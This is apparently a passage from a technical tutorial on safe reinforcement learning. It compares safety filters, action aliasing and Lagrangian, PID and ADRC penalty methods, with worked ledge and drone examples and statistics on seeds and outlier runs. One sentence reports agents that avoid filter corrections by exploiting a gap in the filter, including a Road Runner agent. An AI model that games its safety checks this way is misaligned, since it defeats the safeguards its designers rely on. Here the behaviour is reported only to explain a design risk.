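After each step, the learning algorithm stores the state, the action, the next state and the reward. If the filter changed the action, the designer has to choose which action to store. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options. Suppose, for example, that the robot proposes the shortcut, but the filter makes it take the path and it receives a reward of 6.

- Naive: store the proposed action with the reward that followed. The record says "shortcut, 6".
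- Adaption penalty: do the same, but subtract a penalty for needing a correction. With a penalty of 2, the record says "shortcut, 4".
- Safe action: store the action that the filter executed. The record says "path, 6".
- Both: store the penalised record and the safe-action record.

The safe-action record describes what happened most accurately, but it can distort the training of an on-policy algorithm such as PPO. These algorithms assume that each action appears in the data as often as the current policy would choose it. On the ledge, the untrained policy takes the path 30% of the time, but if the filter replaces every shortcut with the path, the path makes up 80% of the safe-action records. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that came from elsewhere, so they can use the filter's replacements like an expert's demonstrations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also recommend storing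 the proposed action for on-policy algorithms and either action for off-policy algorithms.

With a discrete mask the question doesn't arise, because the agent's action and the executed action are always the same.

### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three kinds of filter on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent balances an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. In the other, it holds a drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone is a "2D quadrotor", which can only tilt and move sideways, up or down. All the filters used the same control invariant set to test whether actions were safe.

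The experiments used five algorithms with ten seeds each: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and the off-policy algorithms TD3, SAC and DQN. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

No filtered agent broke the safety rule, as the theory predicts. Filtered agents also earned more reward than unfiltered agents at the start of training and converged about as fast or faster. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a filtered agent has fewer actions to explore, although they note that an unfiltered agent may sometimes learn more about its environment by trying unsafe actions.

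Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on the quadrotor than projection or masking, averaged over the five algorithms. It also corrected far fewer actions than projection. The intervention rate for masking measures the size of the safe set, so it is not really comparable. With both replacement and projection, adding a constant penalty for each correction gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections.

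Results differ widely between algorithms, which the averages do not show. The table gives the average reward on the quadrotor over 30 test episodes after training for the two on-policy versions of PPO and the off-policy algorithms TD3 and SAC. Higher is better, and the filters stayed on during the test.

| | No filter | Replacement, naive | Replacement, penalty | Replacement, safe action | Projection, naive | Projection, penalty | Projection, safe action |
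|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

For discrete PPO with replacement, which learns on-policy, storing the executed action instead of the proposed one lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised the share of steps that needed a correction from 2% to 82%. The choice made little difference for TD3 and SAC, which learn off-policy.

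The ranking of the filters is less clear. With naive records, replacement did better than projection for three of these algorithms but worse for continuous PPO. Masking was the best filter for TD3, at −0.16, and the worst for continuous PPO, at −0.43. Some of these gaps are smaller than the standard deviation across test episodes. The better replacement function also depended on the algorithm. Random replacement did much better than a failsafe controller for discrete PPO (−0.13 against −0.34) but worse for continuous PPO (−0.39 against −0.27).

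Three of the unfiltered agents in the table failed at the task, with violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96, so filtered agents beat them easily. Unfiltered discrete PPO learned the task, and no filter improved its reward. Krasowski and colleagues also describe unfiltered TD3 as the fastest baseline to converge on the quadrotor, which is hard to reconcile with its test result.

Both tasks also favour filters because the agent earns the most reward near the system's balance point, which is in the middle of the safe set. A filter that keeps the system safe therefore also keeps it close to where the reward is highest. Filters don't help in this way when a robot has to pass close to obstacles.

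Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement with a penalty, using a failsafe controller if safe actions are difficult to sample, and consider masking a good choice for discrete actions. They advise against projection unless a barrier function or a predictive controller already exists, because small numerical errors often made the optimisation problem unsolvable. Projection also leaves the agent at the edge of the safe set, where there may be few safe actions at the next step, and almost none after several unsafe proposals in a row.

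### Action aliasing

Another weakness of projection is that it turns many different proposals into the same executed action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In the steering example, proposals of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 all become 0.6. They lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent cannot tell from the outcome that 0.7 was closer to being safe.

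This matters most for algorithms such as TD3 that train both an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the return that follows an action. Training shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises this estimate. Suppose the best command is 0.2 and the actor currently proposes 0.9. A perfect critic gives every proposal above 0.6 the same value, so its estimate has no slope at 0.9. Training therefore doesn't move the proposal toward 0.2, and the car keeps steering at 0.6.

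A designer can put the filter in either of two places. If it is part of the environment, the learning algorithm needs no changes, and the critic has to infer the filter's effect from data. If it is part of the policy, it becomes the last layer of the actor network, and the critic only evaluates safe actions. The training signal then has to pass backwards through the filter. By the chain rule,

change in executed action = (slope of the filter) × (change in proposed action)

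Above 0.6 the filter's output is constant, so its slope is zero and the training signal disappears. With several motors, only part of the signal disappears, so training can still move the action along the edge of the safe set but not towards the inside. At a corner of the set, where several constraints apply at once, training may be unable to move the action at all.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the safety filter is in the policy or the environment. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, the training updates are identical too. This is true of the actor-critic algorithm A2C because its critic evaluates states rather than actions. With deterministic policies such as TD3's, the results can differ. A filter in the policy always blocks part of the training signal, but a filter in the environment does so only if the critic is accurate,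 since a slightly wrong critic may still slope in a useful direction.

They trained TD3 and A2C on four tasks, with seven runs per setting. The tasks were to control a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point that has to get around obstacles to a goal, and a building's heating, which must balance comfort against electricity costs. For A2C, putting the filter in the environment or in the policy gave the same results, as predicted. For TD3, putting it in the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where there was little difference. Several of the runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

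The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.09 for a proposal of 0.9 and 0.01 for a proposal of 0.7, so the difference again pushes the actor towards the safe set. A constant penalty would leave the estimate flat between the two proposals.

When the filter is part of the environment, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward. This does not help when the filter is part of the policy, because the signal still has to pass through the filter. Adding the penalty directly to the actor's training objective avoids this, but can only push the actor to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict future penalties for the proposed action, bypassing the filter, which can move the actor into the interior of the safe set. The second critic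 worked better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building, but the simpler penalty worked better on the obstacle course, where the best safe action usually lies at the edge.

On every task, at least one of these two versions matched or beat the filter in the environment with a penalty. That comparison somewhat favours the filter in the policy, because it counts the better of two versions on each task. The main results also use the best of four values of w for every method. The filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. An environment filter with a modest penalty is therefore a sensible first choice. The penalty needs some care, because a large w badly hurt TD3 on the pendulum, and every remedy slightly worsened A2C on the obstacle course.

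Replacement causes more aliasing than projection because all unsafe proposals in a given state lead to the same distribution of outcomes. It still did better than projection in the earlier benchmark. One possible reason is that a random safe action usually earns less than a well-chosen one, so the agent's reward clearly drops when it proposes something unsafe. Masking avoids aliasing because a discrete mask leaves no unsafe proposals, and squeezing the range gives each command a different result.

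### What an agent learns behind a filter

A filtered agent can act safely throughout training without learning to avoid unsafe actions. Suppose the filter on the ledge always replaces the shortcut with the path, and the algorithm stores naive records. Proposing either action earns 6, so training doesn't favor the path. The agent may finish training with a policy that always proposes the shortcut, and without the filter, that policy would make it fall on 10% of its choices.

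The replacement function changes this. If the filter replaces the shortcut with either the path or waiting at random, proposing the shortcut earns 3 on average, and the agent learns to propose the path. If the filter always replaces the shortcut with waiting, proposing it earns nothing. A penalty on corrections has a similar effect. With safe-action records or a mask, the agent gets no direct information about the shortcut, so how often it would take the shortcut without the filter depends on its initial settings and what it has learned about other actions.

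Penalizing an agent when the filter steps in gives it an incentive to avoid corrections. The simplest way to avoid them is usually to behave safely, but if the filter has a gap, the agent can also do so by finding the gap. The Road Runner agent in the previous section found one when unsafe actions earned enough reward.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how much agents depended on the filter, using a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, for a maximum return of 250. Its position limits were 5% tighter than the figure itself, so following the path perfectly would break them. The researchers trained PPO with five seeds per setting, then tested each agent from 100 starting points, with and without a predictive filter. The filtered agents in the table also started every training episode from a safe state.

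| Training | Steps with a violation in training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 0.1 | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |
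| Filter, correction penalty weight 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Agents trained with a small correction penalty performed best with the filter, but their returns collapsed without it. At a penalty weight of 10, removing the filter left the average return intact but raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50, so some flights probably went badly wrong. Every agent broke the limits without the filter, including those trained without one, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. The task itself rewards flying past the limits, so these violations are not all due to dependence on the filter. The collapse in return at low penalty weights is much stronger evidence of that dependence.

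The filter did not quite eliminate violations during training either, because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints so that the optimisation always had a solution. In a second simulation, built to prepare agents for a real drone, filtered agents still broke the limits on 2.7% to 11.9% of training steps. For this simulation, they had also added noise and allowed for less model error than the largest they had measured. Engineering compromises like these can remove a filter's hard theoretical guarantee.

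In the first simulation, plain PPO needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as agents with the filter and safe starting states. But training with the filter and all the other changes took about five times as long per step, so reaching that return probably took about twice as much computing time as with plain PPO. On a real robot, where each step is slow and a crash is expensive, needing fewer steps would matter more.

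When the agents flew the real drone with the filter on, the best agent trained with the filter had a return of 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for plain PPO. An agent trained without the filter but with a simple penalty for violations reached 311.7. The penalty alone gave most of the improvement over plain PPO for agents that trained in a simulator and flew with a filter.

The results of Krasowski and colleagues suggest that some agents learn not to need the filter. On the quadrotor, discrete PPO with random replacement and a penalty finished with an intervention rate of 0.00. If the filter never changes an action during an episode, removing it makes no difference to that episode. Continuous PPO with projection and a penalty still needed corrections on 44% of steps, so removing its filter would be risky.

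Counting corrections is therefore a safe way to test whether an agent depends on the filter, because the filter can stay on during the test. But the test has to be long enough, since an agent that needs a correction in one episode out of ten still has about a 4% chance of getting through 30 episodes without one.

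## Limiting unsafe actions with penalties and Lagrange multipliers

When designers can't build a reliable safety filter, or can tolerate failures, they usually let the agent try unsafe actions and penalize it for the consequences. The penalty can be fixed or set by a Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts during training to bring the average level of unsafe behavior to a set limit.

### Choosing a fixed penalty

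The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount w from the reward for each unit of cost:

adjusted reward = reward − w × cost

On the ledge from the first section, the shortcut earns 10 and causes 0.1 falls on average, so with a penalty of w per fall it is worth 10 − 0.1w. The path is worth 6, and the two are equal at w = 40. With a smaller penalty the best policy always takes the shortcut, and with a larger one it never does. At exactly 40 every mixture of the two is equally good, so the penalty doesn't lead the robot to the best policy under the soft constraint, which takes the shortcut 20% of the time. Tuning w can't fix this, because raising it from 39 to 41 moves the robot from 0.1 falls per choice to none.

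In most tasks the agent can also be slightly more careful, for example by slowing down, so the cost changes more gradually with the penalty. The right penalty is still hard to guess. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest penalty that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 on one task, 10 on two and 30 on the other two.

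In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In each task, a simulated robot has to navigate, for example to a goal, while limiting the cost it incurs from hazards. They tested 25 fixed penalties per task, with ten seeds for each penalty. The penalty that just met the cost limit of 25 differed between tasks, and larger penalties lowered the return. The best penalty rose over the three easier tasks but dropped on the hardest, so difficulty did not reliably predict it.

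The right penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the penalty needed by the same constant.

### Learning the penalty during training

The Lagrangian combines the reward, the cost and the limit in one expression:

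L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Solving the original problem is equivalent to finding the best policy against an opponent who picks λ ≥ 0 to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, C(π) − d is positive, and the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by increasing λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which gives L = R(π). The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

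In practice the algorithm alternates. It improves the policy for the current λ, then moves λ a small step in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d), so a downhill step of size η gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

The multiplier increases when the average cost is above the limit and decreases when the cost is below it. It never goes below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the robot for falling.

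*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method needs only small changes to the code of an algorithm such as PPO. But it requires choosing two settings, the starting value of λ and the step size η, instead of one, the penalty. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, cautions that results are sensitive to both. Large values can keep the reward low, and small ones can let the agent break the constraint.

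### Oscillation on the ledge

Take η = 100, a limit of 0.02 falls per choice, and a policy that always takes whichever action is currently better. While λ is below 40, the robot takes the shortcut, and each update adds 100 × (0.1 − 0.02) = 8 to λ. Otherwise it takes the path, and each update subtracts 100 × 0.02 = 2. After climbing from zero, λ repeats this cycle:

| λ before the update | Action | Expected falls per choice | Change in λ |
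|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Shortcut | 0.1 | +8 |
| 46 | Path | 0 | −2 |
| 44 | Path | 0 | −2 |
| 42 | Path | 0 | −2 |
| 40 | Path | 0 | −2 |

The robot takes the shortcut in one update out of five. Over a cycle it averages 0.02 falls and a reward of 6.8, the same as the best policy under the soft constraint. But none of the five policies matches that average, because one causes five times as many falls as the limit allows and the other four never use the shortcut. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment and keeps the latest policy gets either too many falls or no shortcut. To reproduce the average, the designer would have to save all five policies and pick one at random for each choice.

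A smaller η makes λ swing less but does not change the share of shortcuts. With η = 1, λ rises by 0.08 and falls by 0.02, and the robot still takes the shortcut one time in five. What η does change is the amount of harm before the robot first switches to the path. Unless λ hits zero along the way, it is just a running total:

λ = starting value + η × (sum of C(π) − d over all updates so far)

With η = 100, the multiplier rises from 0 to 40 once the excess cost adds up to 0.4, which takes five updates of always choosing the shortcut. With η = 1, the excess cost has to add up to 40, which takes 500 updates.

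A multiplier therefore doesn't exclude unsafe actions. If it starts at zero, it grows only after the agent exceeds the limit. A starting value above 40 prevents the first batch of shortcuts, but the multiplier then falls until the robot tries the ledge again.

Setting the limit to zero helps only partly. λ can then never decrease, so this robot would take the shortcut during four updates and then never again. But a robot whose policy keeps some randomness for exploration would still fall occasionally, and each fall would raise λ permanently.

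Spoor and colleagues observed the early violations in their experiments. Agents trained with an adjusting multiplier first pursued reward and then moved back towards the limit, whereas agents trained with the best fixed penalty were more cautious throughout. At the end of training, the adjusting multiplier matched the best fixed penalty on two tasks and earned more reward on the other two, although training had not fully converged on one of those. The adjusting multiplier therefore saves a great deal of tuning and can improve the result, but it leads to more unsafe exploration early on.

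The swings take longer with a neural network because it changes gradually. Let p be the probability of the shortcut, and let each update change p by 0.01 × (4 − 0.1λ), where 4 − 0.1λ is the shortcut's current advantage over the path. With η = 10, starting from p = 0.2 and λ = 45, p swings between about 0.04 and 0.36, with each cycle taking about 200 updates. The swings occur because λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. λ keeps rising as long as p is above 0.2, so it peaks when p has fallen back to 0.2, and the high penalty then pushes p well below that level.

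Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle lag when they trained Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. In most of the Safety Gym environments, the standard method produced oscillation or an overshoot that was slow to settle.

### Controlling the multiplier

Control engineers would recognise the standard update as integral control, which reacts only to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a type common in industry:

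λ = max(0, K_P × (C − d) + K_I × (running total of C − d) + K_D × (rise in C since the last update))

The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation. The derivative term responds only when cost is rising, even if cost is still below the limit. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to the standard update with step size K_I.

If we add a proportional term with K_P = 200 to the gradual robot on the ledge, each swing is about an eighth as large as the one before. When p is 0.36, the cost is 0.016 over the limit, so the new term adds 3.2 to λ at once, before the total has built up.

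In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues reduced oscillation by raising the standard method's step size, but this lowered the return, apparently because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding a proportional term kept costs steadier and returns high over a wide range of step sizes. In another test, adding a derivative term removed the overshoot. When comparing settings, they averaged four runs for each.

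Later results are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and the standard update, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues compared the standard update with proportional-integral control, without the derivative term, using six seeds:

| Task | Time over the limit, standard | Time over the limit, controlled | Best return, standard | Best return, controlled |
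|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | limit never reached | 18.76 | none |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

The percentages cover only training after the cost first reached the limit of 25, so they exclude the initial violations. The best returns come only from times when the cost was within the limit.

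The controller made λ steadier on all four tasks but clearly reduced violations on only two. This is a weak test of PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. The standard update had a step size of 0.035, which is 350 times K_I. If an agent stayed 25 over the limit, the controlled multiplier would take about 400 updates to reach 1. That may be why the agent never came down to the limit on Goal1. The result still shows that a controller with badly chosen settings can do worse than the standard update.

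### Tightening the budget gradually

At the start of training, the cost is often far above the limit. Demanding full compliance immediately makes the multiplier shoot up, and it may overshoot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, instead give the multiplier a temporary budget that starts at the current cost and shrinks smoothly to the limit. If the cost is x at the start and not yet changing, the budget at time t is

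r(t) = d + (x − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. With a starting cost of 100, a limit of 25 and c = 0.1, the budget is about 80 after 10 updates, 55 after 20 and 28 after 50.

The rest of the method is active disturbance rejection control, or ADRC. An observer, a small calculation that runs alongside training, estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or changes in the policy. The multiplier update then compensates for that drift. PID control is a special case of this update rule.

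Zhang and colleagues tested ADRC with four learning algorithms on two robot tasks. ADRC had the lowest violation rate during training in all eight combinations, 2 to 30 percentage points below PID control. The lowest of these rates was still 29%, so the agents spent much of their training over the limit.

The gradual budget seems to account for much of the gain. In a test with PPO on one task, removing it raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, compared with 79% for PID control. These figures are rough, because in the main comparison the full method had a rate of 47% with PPO on the same task, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

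ADRC still needs tuning. Changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. The gradual budget, like a filter that starts weak, permits early violations by design, so it is best used in a simulator.

### Adding a quadratic term

The ledge robot jumps between always and never taking the shortcut because, for any given λ, the Lagrangian is a straight line in p. The highest point of a straight line is at one of its ends. An augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term that bends the line:

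R(π) − [max(0, λ + ρ(C(π) − d))² − λ²] / (2ρ)

Here ρ sets the strength of the bend. With ρ = 1,000 and λ = 0, the best value of p is 0.6, which causes 0.06 falls. The usual update, with ρ as its step size, then gives λ = 1,000 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 40. At λ = 40 the best value of p is exactly 0.2, so the cost meets the limit and λ stops changing. The robot therefore reaches the constrained optimum after one update. This result depends on knowing the cost exactly and fully optimising the policy before each update, neither of which happens in real training.

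Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, combined the quadratic term with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. A diffusion policy can represent several separate good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, while the usual policy spreads its choices around a single one. Their method met the cost limit on every task they tested. But adding the quadratic term to ordinary SAC brought no consistent improvement, so the term doesn't reliably help every algorithm.

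A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight in every state, which can make an agent too cautious in safe states and too reckless in dangerous ones. A neural network can set a separate multiplier for each state, but adjusting it for one state also changes it for similar states, which makes oscillation worse. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this by adding a quadratic term and training the network towards a calculated target for each state's multiplier. They report steadier training, with better safety and return than earlier methods. They also prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that the network can represent them exactly and that the cost is a convex function of the policy. Neither assumption is likely to hold in deep reinforcement learning.

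### Keeping every policy within the limit

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. Each update looks for a new policy that solves

maximise predicted reward, subject to predicted cost ≤ d and distance from the old policy ≤ δ

The distance limit is needed because the predictions are reliable only for policies close to the one that collected the data. If the current policy exceeds the cost limit, the update has to bring the cost down first. If each update can change p by at most 0.05, the untrained ledge robot would go from 0.5 to 0.2 in six updates and stay there without oscillating.

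With real data the predictions contain errors, and CPO guarantees only that each policy nearly meets the limit. Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed CPO in the original 2019 Safety Gym comparison, although CPO is more complicated and needs a slow search at each update. The *GUARD* benchmark (2023) also found that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, and that CPO-type methods sacrificed safety to keep rewards high, especially on robots with many joints.

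Barrier methods add a term to the objective that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. On the ledge, such an objective could be

6 + 4p + μ log(0.02 − 0.1p)

With μ = 0.2, the best value of p is 0.15, so the robot stays inside the limit and earns a reward of 6.6 instead of 6.8. But training cannot start from the robot's untrained policy, p = 0.5, because the logarithm's argument is negative there and the objective is undefined. Barrier methods need a starting policy that already meets the limit, and noisy cost estimates can still make them fail later.

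None of these methods limits the worst episodes directly. *Saute RL* recorded the cost of episodes during training on Car Goal, a task in which a simulated car drives to a target past hazards:

| Method | Average cost | Cost at the 90th percentile | Cost at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Standard multiplier | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
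| PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Multiplier on the worst cases | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the standard multiplier lowered the average slightly and barely changed the bad episodes. The PID multiplier had a lower average than either but the highest 99th percentile in the table. Sauté adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as it runs out. The results come from the paper that proposed Sauté and cover one task, so Sauté's near-perfect record may not hold on other tasks.

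A designer can also limit the spread of costs as well as their average. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with mean m and standard deviation s:

P(cost ≥ m + ks) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

With k = 3, the bound is 10%. If a policy's episode cost has a mean m of 10 and a standard deviation s of 5, the chance that the cost of a given episode reaches 25 is therefore at most 10%. Constraining m + 3s to at most 25, instead of constraining only m, enforces this limit. The bound is conservative because it has to hold for every possible distribution with the same m and s. The designer also has to estimate s, not just m.

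### When costs are rare

All of these methods rely on an estimate of the current policy's cost. If 2% of episodes contain an unsafe event and each update uses 100 episodes, the expected number of events per update is 2 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 1.4, so the typical error is about 70% of the true value.

If the limit is also 2%, this policy needs no correction. Yet about 13% of batches contain no events, and the multiplier falls as if the policy were perfectly safe. Another 14% contain four or more, and the multiplier rises as if the policy's event rate were at least twice the limit. A batch with no events also gives the policy no examples of what to avoid.

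Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 4,900 episodes per update. For an event that happens in 0.1% of episodes, it would take about 100,000.

Averaging over past batches requires no extra data, but it adds delay, and delay causes oscillation. Spoor and colleagues smoothed the proportional term with a running average that gives 95% of the weight to its previous value. This would reduce an error of 70% to about 11%, but the average would lag by about 19 updates. Derivative control is the most sensitive to noise because it uses the difference between two noisy estimates. In this example, that difference typically varies by 0.02 between batches, which is as large as the limit itself.

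Safety Gym is a poor test of this problem because, at its usual limit, agents meet hazards often and the estimates are fairly good. A method that works well there may do much worse when the event to avoid is a crash that happens once in a thousand trips.

Noise also makes it risky to choose a policy from a training log. Spoor and colleagues suggest that designers could deploy the best policy found during training instead of the last one. If many policies in a run are near the limit, some will look safe only because their batch happened to contain few unsafe events. Designers should therefore test the chosen policy on new episodes before deploying it.

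### Finding faults in the training log

The cost and the multiplier together usually show what has gone wrong.

| Cost | Multiplier | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit for a long time | Climbs slowly | Step size or starting value too small | Raise one of them |
| Swings above and below the limit | Swings too, a quarter of a cycle later | The multiplier lags behind the policy | Add a proportional term |
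| Close to the limit, but the return is poor | Jumps between very low and very high | Step size too large | Lower it and add a proportional term |
| Far below the limit, and the return is poor | High and falling slowly | Overshoot after early violations | Tighten the budget gradually |
| Never comes down to the limit | Rises without levelling off | The limit may be impossible to meet, or the agent is stuck | Check whether any known policy meets the limit |
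| Usually zero, with occasional spikes | Drifts down and jumps after each spike | Unsafe events are rare | Use larger batches, or count near misses as well |
| Average at the limit, some episodes far above it | Steady | The constraint covers only the average | Log the 99th percentile and constrain the tail |
| Below the limit | Zero | No fault, since the constraint is not affecting training | Check that the limit is strict enough |

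These signs are only visible in the curves of individual runs. If ten runs oscillate at different times, their average can be almost flat and stay at the limit, even though every run repeatedly exceeds it.

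## Measuring variance between runs and counting outlier learning curves

To find out whether a constraint made training steadier, a designer trains two groups of runs, which statisticians call arms, one with the constraint and one without it. Before looking at any results, the designer should decide what counts as an outlier and how many runs to train. Afterwards, it helps to plot every curve and report the spread, the worst runs and the number of outliers separately.

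Many studies do not properly analyse the variance between runs. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that only 22 did so, while 38 did not discuss repeated runs at all.

### Fixing the outlier rule

An outlier learning curve usually comes from a run that fails early and never recovers. Researchers need to define this kind of failure numerically before they see the results, because afterwards they can easily find a reason to keep or drop an awkward run.

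Suppose a few pilot runs show that successful agents earn a return of about 900. A run could then count as an outlier if its average return over the last tenth of training is below 450, half of that. Both arms need the same threshold, because if each used half of its own median, a constraint that ruined every run equally would produce no outliers. The pilot runs should not count towards the final comparison.

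The usual rule, which counts a run as an outlier if it is more than three standard deviations from the mean, works badly here. In a sample of n runs, no value can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the sample mean. This limit is 1.8 for five runs and 2.8 for ten, so the rule cannot flag any run in a sample of fewer than 11. In a large sample, it flags failed runs only if they are rare. For example, if failed runs return 0 and the others return about 900, the rule flags the failures only when they make up less than about 10% of runs.

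An OmniSafe case study plots the rewards and costs of all training episodes over five seeds, after filtering out points beyond three standard deviations. It also measures oscillation by the largest constraint violation, which such a filter is likely to remove. Filtering may make a plot easier to read, but the plot then shows little about rare episodes with very high costs.

Any yes-or-no rule is also sensitive to noise near its threshold. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with and without memory in a grid world, found it easy to measure final success reliably but hard to get a reliable yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task. The threshold should therefore sit in a gap between failed and successful runs, if the pilot shows one. Reporting the count at a stricter and a looser threshold as well shows how much the count depends on the threshold.

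### Choosing the number of runs

For a difference in average return, the standard calculation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

where n is the number of runs per arm, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference that the designer wants to detect. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ (the power).

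*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, where σ was about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per arm, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Here σ covers only the spread between seeds, not the variation between checkpoints of a single run.

A few failed runs can make σ enormous. Suppose 10% of runs return 0 and the rest average 900 with a standard deviation of 50. The overall mean is 810, and the variance is

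0.9 × 50² + 0.9 × 0.1 × 900² = 2,250 + 72,900 = 75,150

so the standard deviation is about 274. Ordinary differences among the successful runs account for only 3% of the variance. Halving those differences would lower the standard deviation to 271, while halving the failure rate would lower it to 202.

Counting outliers takes many runs too. If the true outlier rate is 20%, five runs contain no outliers 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. At 95% confidence, zero outliers in five runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. Ten runs per arm are not much better. Suppose two runs without the constraint are outliers and none with it are. If the constraint had no effect, both outliers would land in the same arm 47% of the time. The split would have to be five to none to be significant at the usual 5% level.

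| What the designer wants to detect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| A difference of 100 in average return, σ = 50 | 4 |
| The same difference, σ = 274 | 118 |
| A halved standard deviation, bell-shaped returns | about 18 |
| Outlier rates of 50% and 10% | about 20 |
| Outlier rates of 20% and 5% | about 75 |
| Outlier rates of 10% and 5% | about 435 |

These figures are all approximate and assume 5% significance and 80% power. The first is slightly too low because the formula is less accurate for very small samples. For rates of 20% and 5%, an exact test needs nearly 90 runs per arm.

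*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and concludes that going beyond five adds little on most tasks. The confidence interval narrowed from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. Five seeds may be enough to estimate an average, but they will often miss outliers. On two of the tasks, the interval was wider at 20 seeds than at three because the first three runs happened to agree.

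Small samples also give poor estimates of spread. Even if returns follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 50 measured across five runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 30 to 144.

Pairing seeds, which means using the same list of seeds in both arms, can reduce the number of runs needed. The variance of the difference between the two averages is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between runs that share a seed. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed, but a correlation of zero brings no saving, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes. A safety filter probably weakens the correlation, because the two runs collect different experience once the filter changes an early action. Pairing is worth trying because it requires no extra runs, but it would be unwise to plan for fewer runs because of it.

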